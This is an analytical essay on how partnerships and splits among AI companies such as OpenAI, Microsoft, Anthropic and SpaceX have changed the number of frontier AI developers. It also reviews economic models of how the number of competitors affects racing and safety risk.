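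Sutskever's break with OpenAI was more bitter. He voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, then called for his return a few days later. In testimony for Musk's lawsuit, he said he had sent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the firing found that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from worries about product safety. Sutskever left in May 2024 and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure wouldn't interfere. That plan is at least an implied criticism of OpenAI.

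Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever and resigned the same week, made the most direct complaint about safety, writing that it had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic rather than starting a company.

When Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024, she said only that she wanted time to explore. The following February, she announced Thinking Machines Lab, with a team of mostly former OpenAI colleagues. Neither side has described a dispute over safety. Control seems a likelier reason for the split, since press reports said that Murati's vote on the new company's board could outweigh all the others combined.

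All these accounts are incomplete. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened in its paperwork to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Altman said the company had never carried out the threat, and it dropped the terms after reporters published them. Still, a former employee's silence in those years is weak evidence that they had no complaints.

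### Why hold-up explains these splits badly

In the economists' examples, the investor is stuck because it owns a press or a factory that is worth little elsewhere. Researchers' most valuable asset is their knowledge, which they take with them when they leave. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law protects particular documents and designs, but researchers who leave still remember which experiments failed.

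A firm can still penalize employees for leaving. Rijo found that the contracts Anthropic filed for its listing include a special kind of stock for employees, who lose it if they join a competitor. The penalty is mild, because Anthropic says the stock carries votes on only a few matters and has no economic value.

Researchers who leave a lab can't take its computing power with them. Like the chef in Hart and Moore's example, who needed a yacht, a departing team needs a cluster of chips or an investor who will pay for one, so splits between people tend to create new partnerships between companies. Anthropic turned to Google and Amazon within about two years of its founding. Safe Superintelligence took money from Google's parent company and trained on Google's chips.

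Two episodes come closer to hold-up. Musk was OpenAI's main funder when he stopped paying during a negotiation over control, and OpenAI had few other sources of money. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board brought Altman back. The board could not replace them, so it gave in.

The new companies have also lost senior people to competitors. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025. In January 2026, Barret Zoph and two other senior people at Thinking Machines went back to OpenAI on the day Murati announced Zoph's departure. Press reports said Thinking Machines had accused Zoph of sharing confidential information with competitors. OpenAI said it did not share those concerns.

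### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic while building their own models. Amazon had announced its Titan models five months before it first invested in September 2023, and it now sells a family called Nova. Google offers Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. The two stakes had cost the investors roughly $51 billion and were worth about $308 billion at the offer price. Lichtenberg describes the 12% cap on Amazon's holding as a limit on converting its loans to Anthropic into shares, which would explain how Amazon can own more than 12%. Converting all the loans would raise its stake to 23.6%.

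Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, along with the $110 billion it owes Amazon by 2036. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end either contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, not if Anthropic needs less capacity than expected.

Amazon and Google have both agreed to provide Anthropic with more money, subject to conditions. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their contracts. Google agreed in March to provide up to $20 billion more, depending partly on Anthropic's revenue and partly on its computing agreements with other companies. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing, which reduces that sum by as much as $10 billion. Amazon's terms give it some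 of the benefits of exclusivity, because they give Anthropic a reason to keep growing on Amazon's cloud without forbidding it to use others.

The deals have grown mainly because Anthropic has grown. Its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026, according to the investor guide *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Demand for Claude Code, its programming tool, and Cowork, an assistant for office work, surprised the company, which then looked for computing capacity wherever it could find it, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Its commitment to Microsoft, for example, rose from $30 billion in November 2025 to a minimum of $44.9 billion a year later.

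### What has kept these partnerships together

One possible explanation is that Anthropic has several suppliers. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as a single pool. That makes its software less specific to any one partner, so each partner has less leverage over it. But Anthropic still ran short of compute, and by the spring of 2026 it was limiting how much its paying customers could use Claude. OpenAI has also had several suppliers since 2025, but it still renegotiated with Microsoft six months later.

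The lack of exclusivity looks more important. Anthropic called Google its "preferred" cloud provider in February 2023 and Amazon its "primary" one that September, but it remained free to deal with both. When demand surged, it could sign with Microsoft without first asking Amazon to give something up, whereas OpenAI needed two rounds of negotiation to get the same freedom.

But if dissolution means losing the terms that keep partners from competing, a partnership without such terms can't dissolve, however badly the partners get on. A fairer test is whether they still do business with each other, and Microsoft and OpenAI clearly do. Anthropic's partnerships have been calmer than theirs, but the outcomes differ less than you'd expect from the headlines.

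It probably also helped that everyone accepted the rivalry from the start. Google was free to improve Gemini, and Anthropic can't have felt betrayed when it did. But their interests still conflict. Anthropic says in its prospectus that selling through cloud marketplaces gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that they may favour other developers in which they have invested. Amazon's investment in OpenAI makes that a real possibility. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships as its chair, said in November that these investments create "the deep kind of conflicts".

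Anthropic seems to be relying a little less on its partners' marketplaces. They brought in 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). That is still well above their 32% share in 2024.

Control may matter as much as any of this. Microsoft got what it wanted from OpenAI in 2025 because OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's consent. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI after disagreeing over how to run it, made sure to keep control of their own company. A trust with no financial interest chooses most of the directors, and the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon and Google have no known equivalent of Microsoft's veto, though the parts of their contracts that Anthropic blacked out before publishing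 them could give them one.

Microsoft's purchases from Anthropic show that a non-exclusive deal needs little loyalty. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, retells a report by The Information that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, proposed paying for Anthropic's models in Copilot in the summer of 2025. Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models at no extra cost, and Lamanna recalled that the idea was "heresy". Microsoft agreed because Anthropic's models were better at the mathematics in Excel and at making slides. Lamanna also thought it dangerous to build Copilot around one model's behavior for too long, the same worry about lock-in that Xu and colleagues describe. Microsoft is now on course to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year. But when OpenAI's models caught up, Lamanna shifted work back to them because they cost nothing extra.

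### Renting computing from a direct rival

Cloud companies routinely rent to competitors. OpenAI, for instance, has rented capacity from Google since 2025. More surprisingly, Musk has let a rival use machines that his company built for its own models.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, under the name SpaceXAI, as IDC (2026) explains. In May 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) connects the deal to Anthropic's struggle to serve its customers, and Anthropic relaxed its usage limits when it announced the deal. SpaceX could spare the site because its mixture of chip types made it a poor place to train Grok, xAI's own model, according to Tom's Hardware. Musk said that nobody he had met at Anthropic had "set off my evil detector".

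In June, Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips. By October, the companies had raised that to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was running, or up to $120.5 billion by 2029 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Google also rents from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*).

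Almost nothing in this partnership binds the two companies. Either can leave on 90 days' notice after January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. Musk said the short term was SpaceX's idea. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily give the machines to other customers or use them for its own models if Anthropic left. If that is right, the investment isn't specific to Anthropic, and hold-up theory would predict a short, simple contract like this one.

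But SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on the agreements, because it would have had to publish them if its business had depended on them substantially. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Other customers who could pay $3.1 billion a month might be harder to find than SpaceX suggested.

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term commitments in the third quarter, and told investors that this flexible capacity cost significantly more than similar capacity on long contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) assumes that Anthropic would give up its SpaceX contracts first. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, could also end them, and it might want the machines back for Grok. It can give notice months before much of the capacity that Anthropic has ordered elsewhere is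 due to arrive. The spring of 2027 would be a good opportunity for hold-up, in which SpaceX threatens to leave unless Anthropic accepts worse terms.

### Apple and Inflection

Apple's partnerships are the easiest to leave because it has invested little in any one supplier. When it announced the ChatGPT deal in 2024, it said it hoped to add other companies' models later. In January 2026 it agreed with Google to base the next generation of its own models on Gemini, and in October Rijo listed it as using Gemini for Siri. Apple could replace OpenAI as the main supplier because little of Siri depended on ChatGPT. OpenAI lost the large flow of new subscribers it had hoped for, but it had invested little in the deal that it couldn't use elsewhere.

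Apple and OpenAI may yet become rivals over hardware rather than Siri. OpenAI plans to make consumer devices, and in 2025 it bought a hardware start-up co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer. Apple also trains its own models, but it decided to build on Google's instead of trying to catch up alone.

Microsoft absorbed most of Inflection, a startup it had backed. Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection with the investor Reid Hoffman, and in 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. It trained a capable model and a friendly chatbot called Pi, but didn't find a good way to make money from them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection survived under new management and switched to selling software to businesses.

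Parekh counts the hiring as part of a "backup plan" that Microsoft began that year to rely less on OpenAI. The hiring worked because an AI developer's main asset is its staff, who can change employers. Microsoft didn't need to buy Inflection's shares or take over its remaining obligations. The people it hired then built the models Microsoft now uses to compete with OpenAI, so absorbing Inflection's team helped turn Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI into a rivalry.

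### How the cases compare

| Case | Exclusive? | Who depended on whom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and OpenAI | No | OpenAI on Musk's money | He left in 2018 and founded a rival in 2023 |
| OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines | Only while they worked there | OpenAI on their skills, they on its computing | Three new developers |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes, until 2026 | Each on the other | Rivals that still trade |
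| Amazon and Anthropic | No | Anthropic for computing and customers, Amazon for a large tenant | Growing |
| Google and Anthropic | No | Much the same | Growing |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | No | Anthropic for capacity at short notice, SpaceX for a third of its revenue | Growing, but either can leave in 2027 |
| Apple and OpenAI | No | Neither very much | Apple chose Google for the new Siri |
| Microsoft and Inflection | No | Inflection on Microsoft's money | Absorbed in 2024 |

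The table is consistent with the idea that exclusivity makes break-ups worse. But only one of the company partnerships, Microsoft and OpenAI's, was exclusive, so almost anything else peculiar to that partnership could explain the pattern equally well. All three growing partnerships involve Anthropic. They may be growing because of how Anthropic writes contracts, or simply because it has been selling a lot of software.

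The partnerships that have lasted are also young. Three years into theirs, Microsoft and OpenAI were close enough that Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion. No one knows how many less publicized partnerships have failed in the meantime. Cen and colleagues collected more than 13,000 public documents on the links between AI companies, but warn that private deals are missing from them.

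Anthropic's partnerships have existed only while demand for its models was rising and computing power was scarce, which gave both sides strong reasons to expand them. If demand falls while Anthropic still owes its minimum payments, Amazon and Google will have to decide whether to enforce the contracts against a company they partly own.

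## How a break-up changes the number of frontier developers

Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI in October 2025, but it is hard to check whether this added a frontier developer. Regulators and researchers count developers by computing power, test scores, revenue or what a company says it is trying to build, and these methods produce different lists.

### Ways of counting

California's AI safety law, SB 53, has the most precise definition of a frontier developer. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the term means anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

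Few companies publish how much computing they use to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate which models cross the threshold. In October 2025, analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that only a few had crossed it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model reaches the threshold, which is wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that xAI used 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train Grok-3, released in the first half of 2025.

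Many of Epoch AI's other estimates are much less certain. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations but called the figure speculative. When Epoch tested its method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the Claude Opus 4 estimate is too high by that much, the model is below the threshold. Training runs also keep growing, so Epoch expects many models to pass any threshold that regulators don't raise. The number of frontier developers under SB 53 will therefore tend to rise even if no partnership breaks up.

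Revenue alone is a poor guide to whether a company is a frontier developer. Apple earns far more than $500 million but has chosen to build on Google's models, while a start-up could train a leading model before it sells anything. Stated aims don't show what a company has built. Safe Superintelligence wants to build the most advanced AI, but it had no model among those Epoch had scored by early August 2026.

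Another approach is to estimate all the computing power a developer uses, including for experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

Test scores come closest to what most people mean by the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counts six developers with a model scoring above 50 on its index in mid-July. Another way is to count developers by how far they trail the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led that index on 2 August with 162.5. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024,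 so a developer 7 points behind is very roughly six months behind.

| Measure | Date | Count | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest users of computing (Epoch AI) | December 2025 | 5 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI |
| Score above 50 (Artificial Analysis) | July 2026 | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z AI, Meta |
| Within 7 points of the leader (Epoch AI) | August 2026 | 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Alibaba |
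| Within 14 points of the leader (Epoch AI) | August 2026 | 10 | Those four, plus Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Meta, SpaceXAI, Z AI, Thinking Machines |

Google had nearly as much computing power as OpenAI in July but no model scoring above 50. It has since released Gemini 4, and any sensible list today would include it. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek do well on tests but aren't among Epoch's five big users of computing. The counts based on distance are also less exact than they look, because a single score often has a margin of error of about three points either way.

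### Does Microsoft count?

Microsoft was not yet close to the lead when it released its first reasoning model in June 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the model as among the strongest of similar size, a modest claim because the model is medium-sized. Pritchard (2026), in *Microsoft MAI vs Claude*, compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks, and Opus did better on three. Opus 4.6 was four months old by then and nearly 7 points behind OpenAI's best model on Epoch's index.

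Microsoft had improved a lot by November. Faisal reports that GPT-3.5 had scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's text-prediction test, where lower is better. Microsoft scored 0.819, well ahead of both but behind OpenAI's newest models. Microsoft also compared its finished products with newer rivals. Microsoft AI says its programming model reaches 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. It also chose GPT-6.1 Sol for comparison, but OpenAI had released its GPT-6.2 models by the day Microsoft published the results.

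Epoch's scores up to August include only Microsoft's small Phi models, so there is no independent score to compare with the leaders'. The evidence suggests that Microsoft is less than a year behind. The gap may be less than six months, but a good base model and a good programming model don't prove that.

Microsoft's status under SB 53 is also unclear. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that the first stage of training took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, so they could have done at most 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time. At a typical 40% of that speed, the total was about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, half the law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Lower-precision arithmetic could double the total, and the law also counts computing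 used in later stages of training. Microsoft could therefore be close to the frontier in ability but fall just short of the legal definition.

Microsoft would probably have tried to become a frontier developer even without the break-up. It announced MAI-1-preview, its first large language model built entirely in-house, on 28 August 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. That was two months before the new agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft trained the model on about 15,000 H100s, and Dataconomy reports that it started in 13th place on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Microsoft had the staff, the chips and the intention, but its old contract would reportedly have held it back until 2030, so the break-up probably brought its entry forward by several years.

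### Adding up the break-ups

The number of frontier developers rises by one when a contract stops barring a company from frontier work and that company enters. A team that leaves to found its own company also adds one, but only if the new company reaches the frontier. The number falls by one when a partner absorbs a frontier developer, and stays the same when partners loosen their terms and no company enters.

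| Case | Outcome | Within 7 points | Within 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI | New company | +1 | +1 |
| Musk leaves OpenAI and later founds xAI | New company | 0 | +1 |
| Murati leaves OpenAI and founds Thinking Machines | New company | 0 | +1 |
| Sutskever leaves OpenAI and co-founds Safe Superintelligence | New company, no scored model | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft gains the right to pursue AGI | Barred partner enters | 0 or +1 | +1 |
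| Microsoft hires most of Inflection's staff | Absorption | 0 | −1 |
| Apple turns from OpenAI to Google | Change of supplier | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon, Google and SpaceX work with Anthropic | No break-up | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **+1 or +2** | **+3** |

Inflection is the hardest case to classify. By its own account, its last model before the Microsoft deal took 40% as much computing to train as GPT-4 and came close to GPT-4's performance a year after GPT-4's release. That puts Inflection about a year behind the lead at the time. It also hadn't found a good way to make money, so it might have stopped developing frontier models even without the deal.

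Most of the increase comes from people leaving OpenAI, not from break-ups between companies. Without those departures, Microsoft's entry offsets Inflection's disappearance under the looser standard. So far there is little evidence that break-ups between companies greatly increase the number of developers, though there is only one clear case of a barred partner entering.

### Partnerships also create developers

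These totals compare each break-up with a world in which the partners stayed together, but partnerships also helped create some of the developers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud providers. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

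OpenAI would have struggled to replace Microsoft's support in 2019, when it had no popular product and capped its investors' returns. By 2025 it could attract SoftBank and other large investors, so it needed Microsoft much less. The partnership probably mattered most before ChatGPT, when few other investors would have taken the risk.

If Microsoft and OpenAI had never become partners, Microsoft might have built its own models much earlier, as Bill Gates wanted. There could then have been one or two frontier developers between them, or none if OpenAI had run out of money and Microsoft had failed to catch up. A lasting partnership would have kept the number at one until 2030. The break-up has brought it to two, if Microsoft counts as a frontier developer. The break-up therefore adds at most one developer compared with a lasting partnership, but nobody can say with confidence whether the number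 is higher today than it would have been without a partnership.

Anthropic became a leading developer without any break-up between companies. Several of its founders had worked on GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on machines supplied by Microsoft. Amazon and Google then helped Anthropic grow by giving it money and computing power. A policy that discouraged partnerships like theirs might reduce the number of developers more than one that kept existing partners together.

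### What keeps the number down

Many large companies could afford a single training run. In June 2026, Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX about $3,800 a month for each chip it rented. At that price, the 16,000 chips that Microsoft used for 38 days would cost less than $80 million. The figure is rough because the chips aren't the same, but these companies could afford several times as much.

The rest of the work costs far more than the final training run. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A newcomer has to pay for its own failed experiments, further training and enough capacity to serve customers. It has to keep paying, because a model that is close to the lead now will be well behind in a year. Microsoft can spread these costs over its existing software business, but most start-ups can't.

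Access to chips also limits the number of frontier developers. Demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), even though the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each part of the supply chain is by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, the same as a market with nearly nine equal-sized companies. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100 because one company does close to 90% of it, and three companies make almost all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. When a partnership breaks up, more developers compete for chips from the same few suppliers, and the cloud company has an advantage because it already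 owns data centres.

Experienced researchers are also scarce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. A new developer can therefore weaken existing ones by hiring their staff, as Microsoft did, or be weakened by losing its own staff to them, as Thinking Machines was when senior people returned to OpenAI.

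### How many are close to the lead

The number of developers near the frontier has grown faster than break-ups can explain. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. Six weeks later, Z AI, SpaceXAI, Meta and Moonshot did too. Of those four, only SpaceXAI resulted even partly from a split described here, through Musk, who had left OpenAI eight years earlier. A fixed score also becomes easier to reach as all developers improve. Counting only developers within three points of the leader would leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot.

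Every model that set a new record on Epoch's index between February and August 2026 came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Without the split that created Anthropic, one developer might have been the clear leader for much of the year, even if the total number of developers had been almost the same.

A former partner that starts well behind the leaders may not stay there for long, because developers further back can catch up quickly. Between April and the end of July, Moonshot's best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 151.0 to 157.3 and DeepSeek's rose from 149.2 to 154.4, while the leaders gained less than four points. According to Epoch, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

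## How the number of developers affects the pressure to race

If Microsoft has become a frontier developer, OpenAI and Anthropic have one more competitor, but they won't necessarily work faster because of it. Nobody has measured how the number of developers affects their pace. That number has grown along with chip supply, funding and model capabilities, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

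The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual argument that a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. This is a reason to expect competition to increase danger, but it doesn't settle whether six competitors are worse than three. Researchers have tried to answer that question with mathematical models and reached different conclusions, mainly because they made different assumptions about what a developer gives up by being careful and who suffers when it isn't.

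### Teams that cut safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model that most of the later papers cite. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

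Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is 10, capabilities range from 0 to 10, so the one point a team gains by dropping every precaution makes little difference.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if it wins, which happens with probability 1 ÷ n. The gain and the cost balance when

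s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or when s reaches its maximum of 1. Each team is less careful when there are more teams, because it is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risks. If they all know everyone's capability, the strongest team looks at its lead over the second and sets its safety at that lead divided by e. It can afford to be careful only when nobody is close behind. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

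| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 61% | 67% |

Adding a third team increases the danger more than adding a fifth, and information about capability matters less as the number of teams grows. More teams mean more danger except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

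### Dividing a fixed supply of resources

In that model, being careful lowers a team's score but uses up no resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that firms have scarce resources, so whatever they spend on speed they can't spend on safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI.

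In a model where the industry's total resources stay fixed, dividing them among more firms leads the firms together to put more into speed and less into safety. This raises conditional doom risk, the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe if it arrives.

They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it was in the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. This may partly explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why a firm might sincerely want rules that slow everyone down.

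Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, but more dangerous if it is above. This is probably because a firm that expects to profit from AGI has something to protect, so it spends some of the extra chips and money on safety, whereas a firm that is racing only because others are has less reason to do so.

If this is right, restricting chips could make an industry with few developers less safe. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. One firm can also help by committing to go slower. If its rivals believe it, they should slow down too.

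### Why a third competitor might make the race safer

An earlier paper by one of the three economists reaches the opposite result. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that the race is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes a little safer with each additional one.

In this model, each of N players decides how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the loosest player's choice affects that risk. A player that is stricter than its rivals therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all of them end up equally loose. The player that most wants to win determines that shared level.

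The more rivals a developer has, the less it gains by loosening its restrictions slightly, because a small improvement is less likely to decide who wins. The gain is proportional to (N − 1) ÷ N², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. The main downside doesn't shrink in the same way, because a catastrophe is just as bad for each developer however many others share it.

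In an example from Polborn, the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and the risk depends far more on how decisive a small lead is than on the number of competitors. If a 1% stronger technology improves a player's odds against each rival by about a third, the formula gives a probability of catastrophe of 42% with two players, 39% with three, 35% with four and 32% with five. If the same advantage improves the odds by only 3%, the probability is 6.7% with two players and 4.5% with five.

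Two assumptions explain why Polborn disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues. In the Armstrong model without information, a team gains as much by cutting safety when it has many rivals as when it has one, while the downside for the team shrinks because it will probably lose anyway. In Polborn's model, the gain shrinks as the number of rivals grows, but most of the downside remains. Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda adds a reason for danger to rise with the number of firms, because safety competes with speed for resources. That assumption looks closer to frontier AI, where safety research needs chips and skilled people.

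The optimistic result also depends on the players settling on the safest outcome they can sustain. In this model, it is always possible that every player will be completely reckless instead, since a player gains nothing by being the only careful one.

### What one more lab does to the case for delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much safety a lab would have to gain to accept another month of delay. In the paper's model, each lab chooses what share of its chips to use for making its AI more capable. It uses a fixed 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

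A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Delay can help because safety research continues, so labs know more when they reach each dangerous level. It can also hurt because labs spend longer with models that are already dangerous. In Gan's main case, the benefit is larger than the harm.

The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs in a given month if none has occurred yet. Adding it up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup> (here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). An H of 1.39 gives a probability of 75%. A lab accepts another month of delay only if

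V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × Π ÷ (Π + N × B)

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the cut in cumulative hazard from a month's delay, counted as if every lab delayed.
- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later. It is 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start matters. At 0.075, each month of lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%.
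- Π is the value of the commercial prize, which one lab wins.
- B is what each lab is worth without the prize. The prize is three times as large, so Π = 3B.

The condition follows from one lab's decision about whether to delay. A lab that delays alone removes only V ÷ N of the hazard, because the other labs carry on. It gives up r by being paid later, and κ × (N − 1) ÷ N × Π ÷ (Π + N × B) by letting its rivals get ahead. Multiplying each of these terms by N gives the formula.

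The N in front of r reflects what Gan calls the hazard externality. A lab's research endangers every lab, but the lab counts only the danger to itself. The more labs there are, the larger the share of the total danger each one ignores. The second term reflects the contest for the prize, which one lab can win only at the others' expense.

| | 2 labs | 3 labs | 4 labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| N × r | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1.0% |
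| Contest term | 7.5% × 1 × 3/5 = 4.5% | 7.5% × 2 × 3/6 = 7.5% | 7.5% × 3 × 3/7 = 9.6% |
| Smallest cut in hazard a lab accepts for a month's delay | 5.0% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Share of chips used for capability research | 11% | 50% | 95% |
| Length of the race | 28 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 53% | 75% | 81% |

Suppose a month's delay would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 73%, a cut of 7.7% in Gan's units. A lab with one rival would accept the delay, but a lab with two rivals would refuse it. If a common rule set the same pace for all three labs, they would accept a month's delay for a cut as small as 0.25%, because none would lose ground to a rival. The race would then take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

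These results assume that the total hazard at a given pace is the same for two labs as for four. This is convenient for studying incentives, but it means that each new lab makes each existing one less dangerous. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. The smallest acceptable cut is then 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four. A fourth lab makes the others slightly more willing to wait, because each has a smaller chance of the prize. Each lab's research share can therefore fall as labs join, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs are doing dangerous work.

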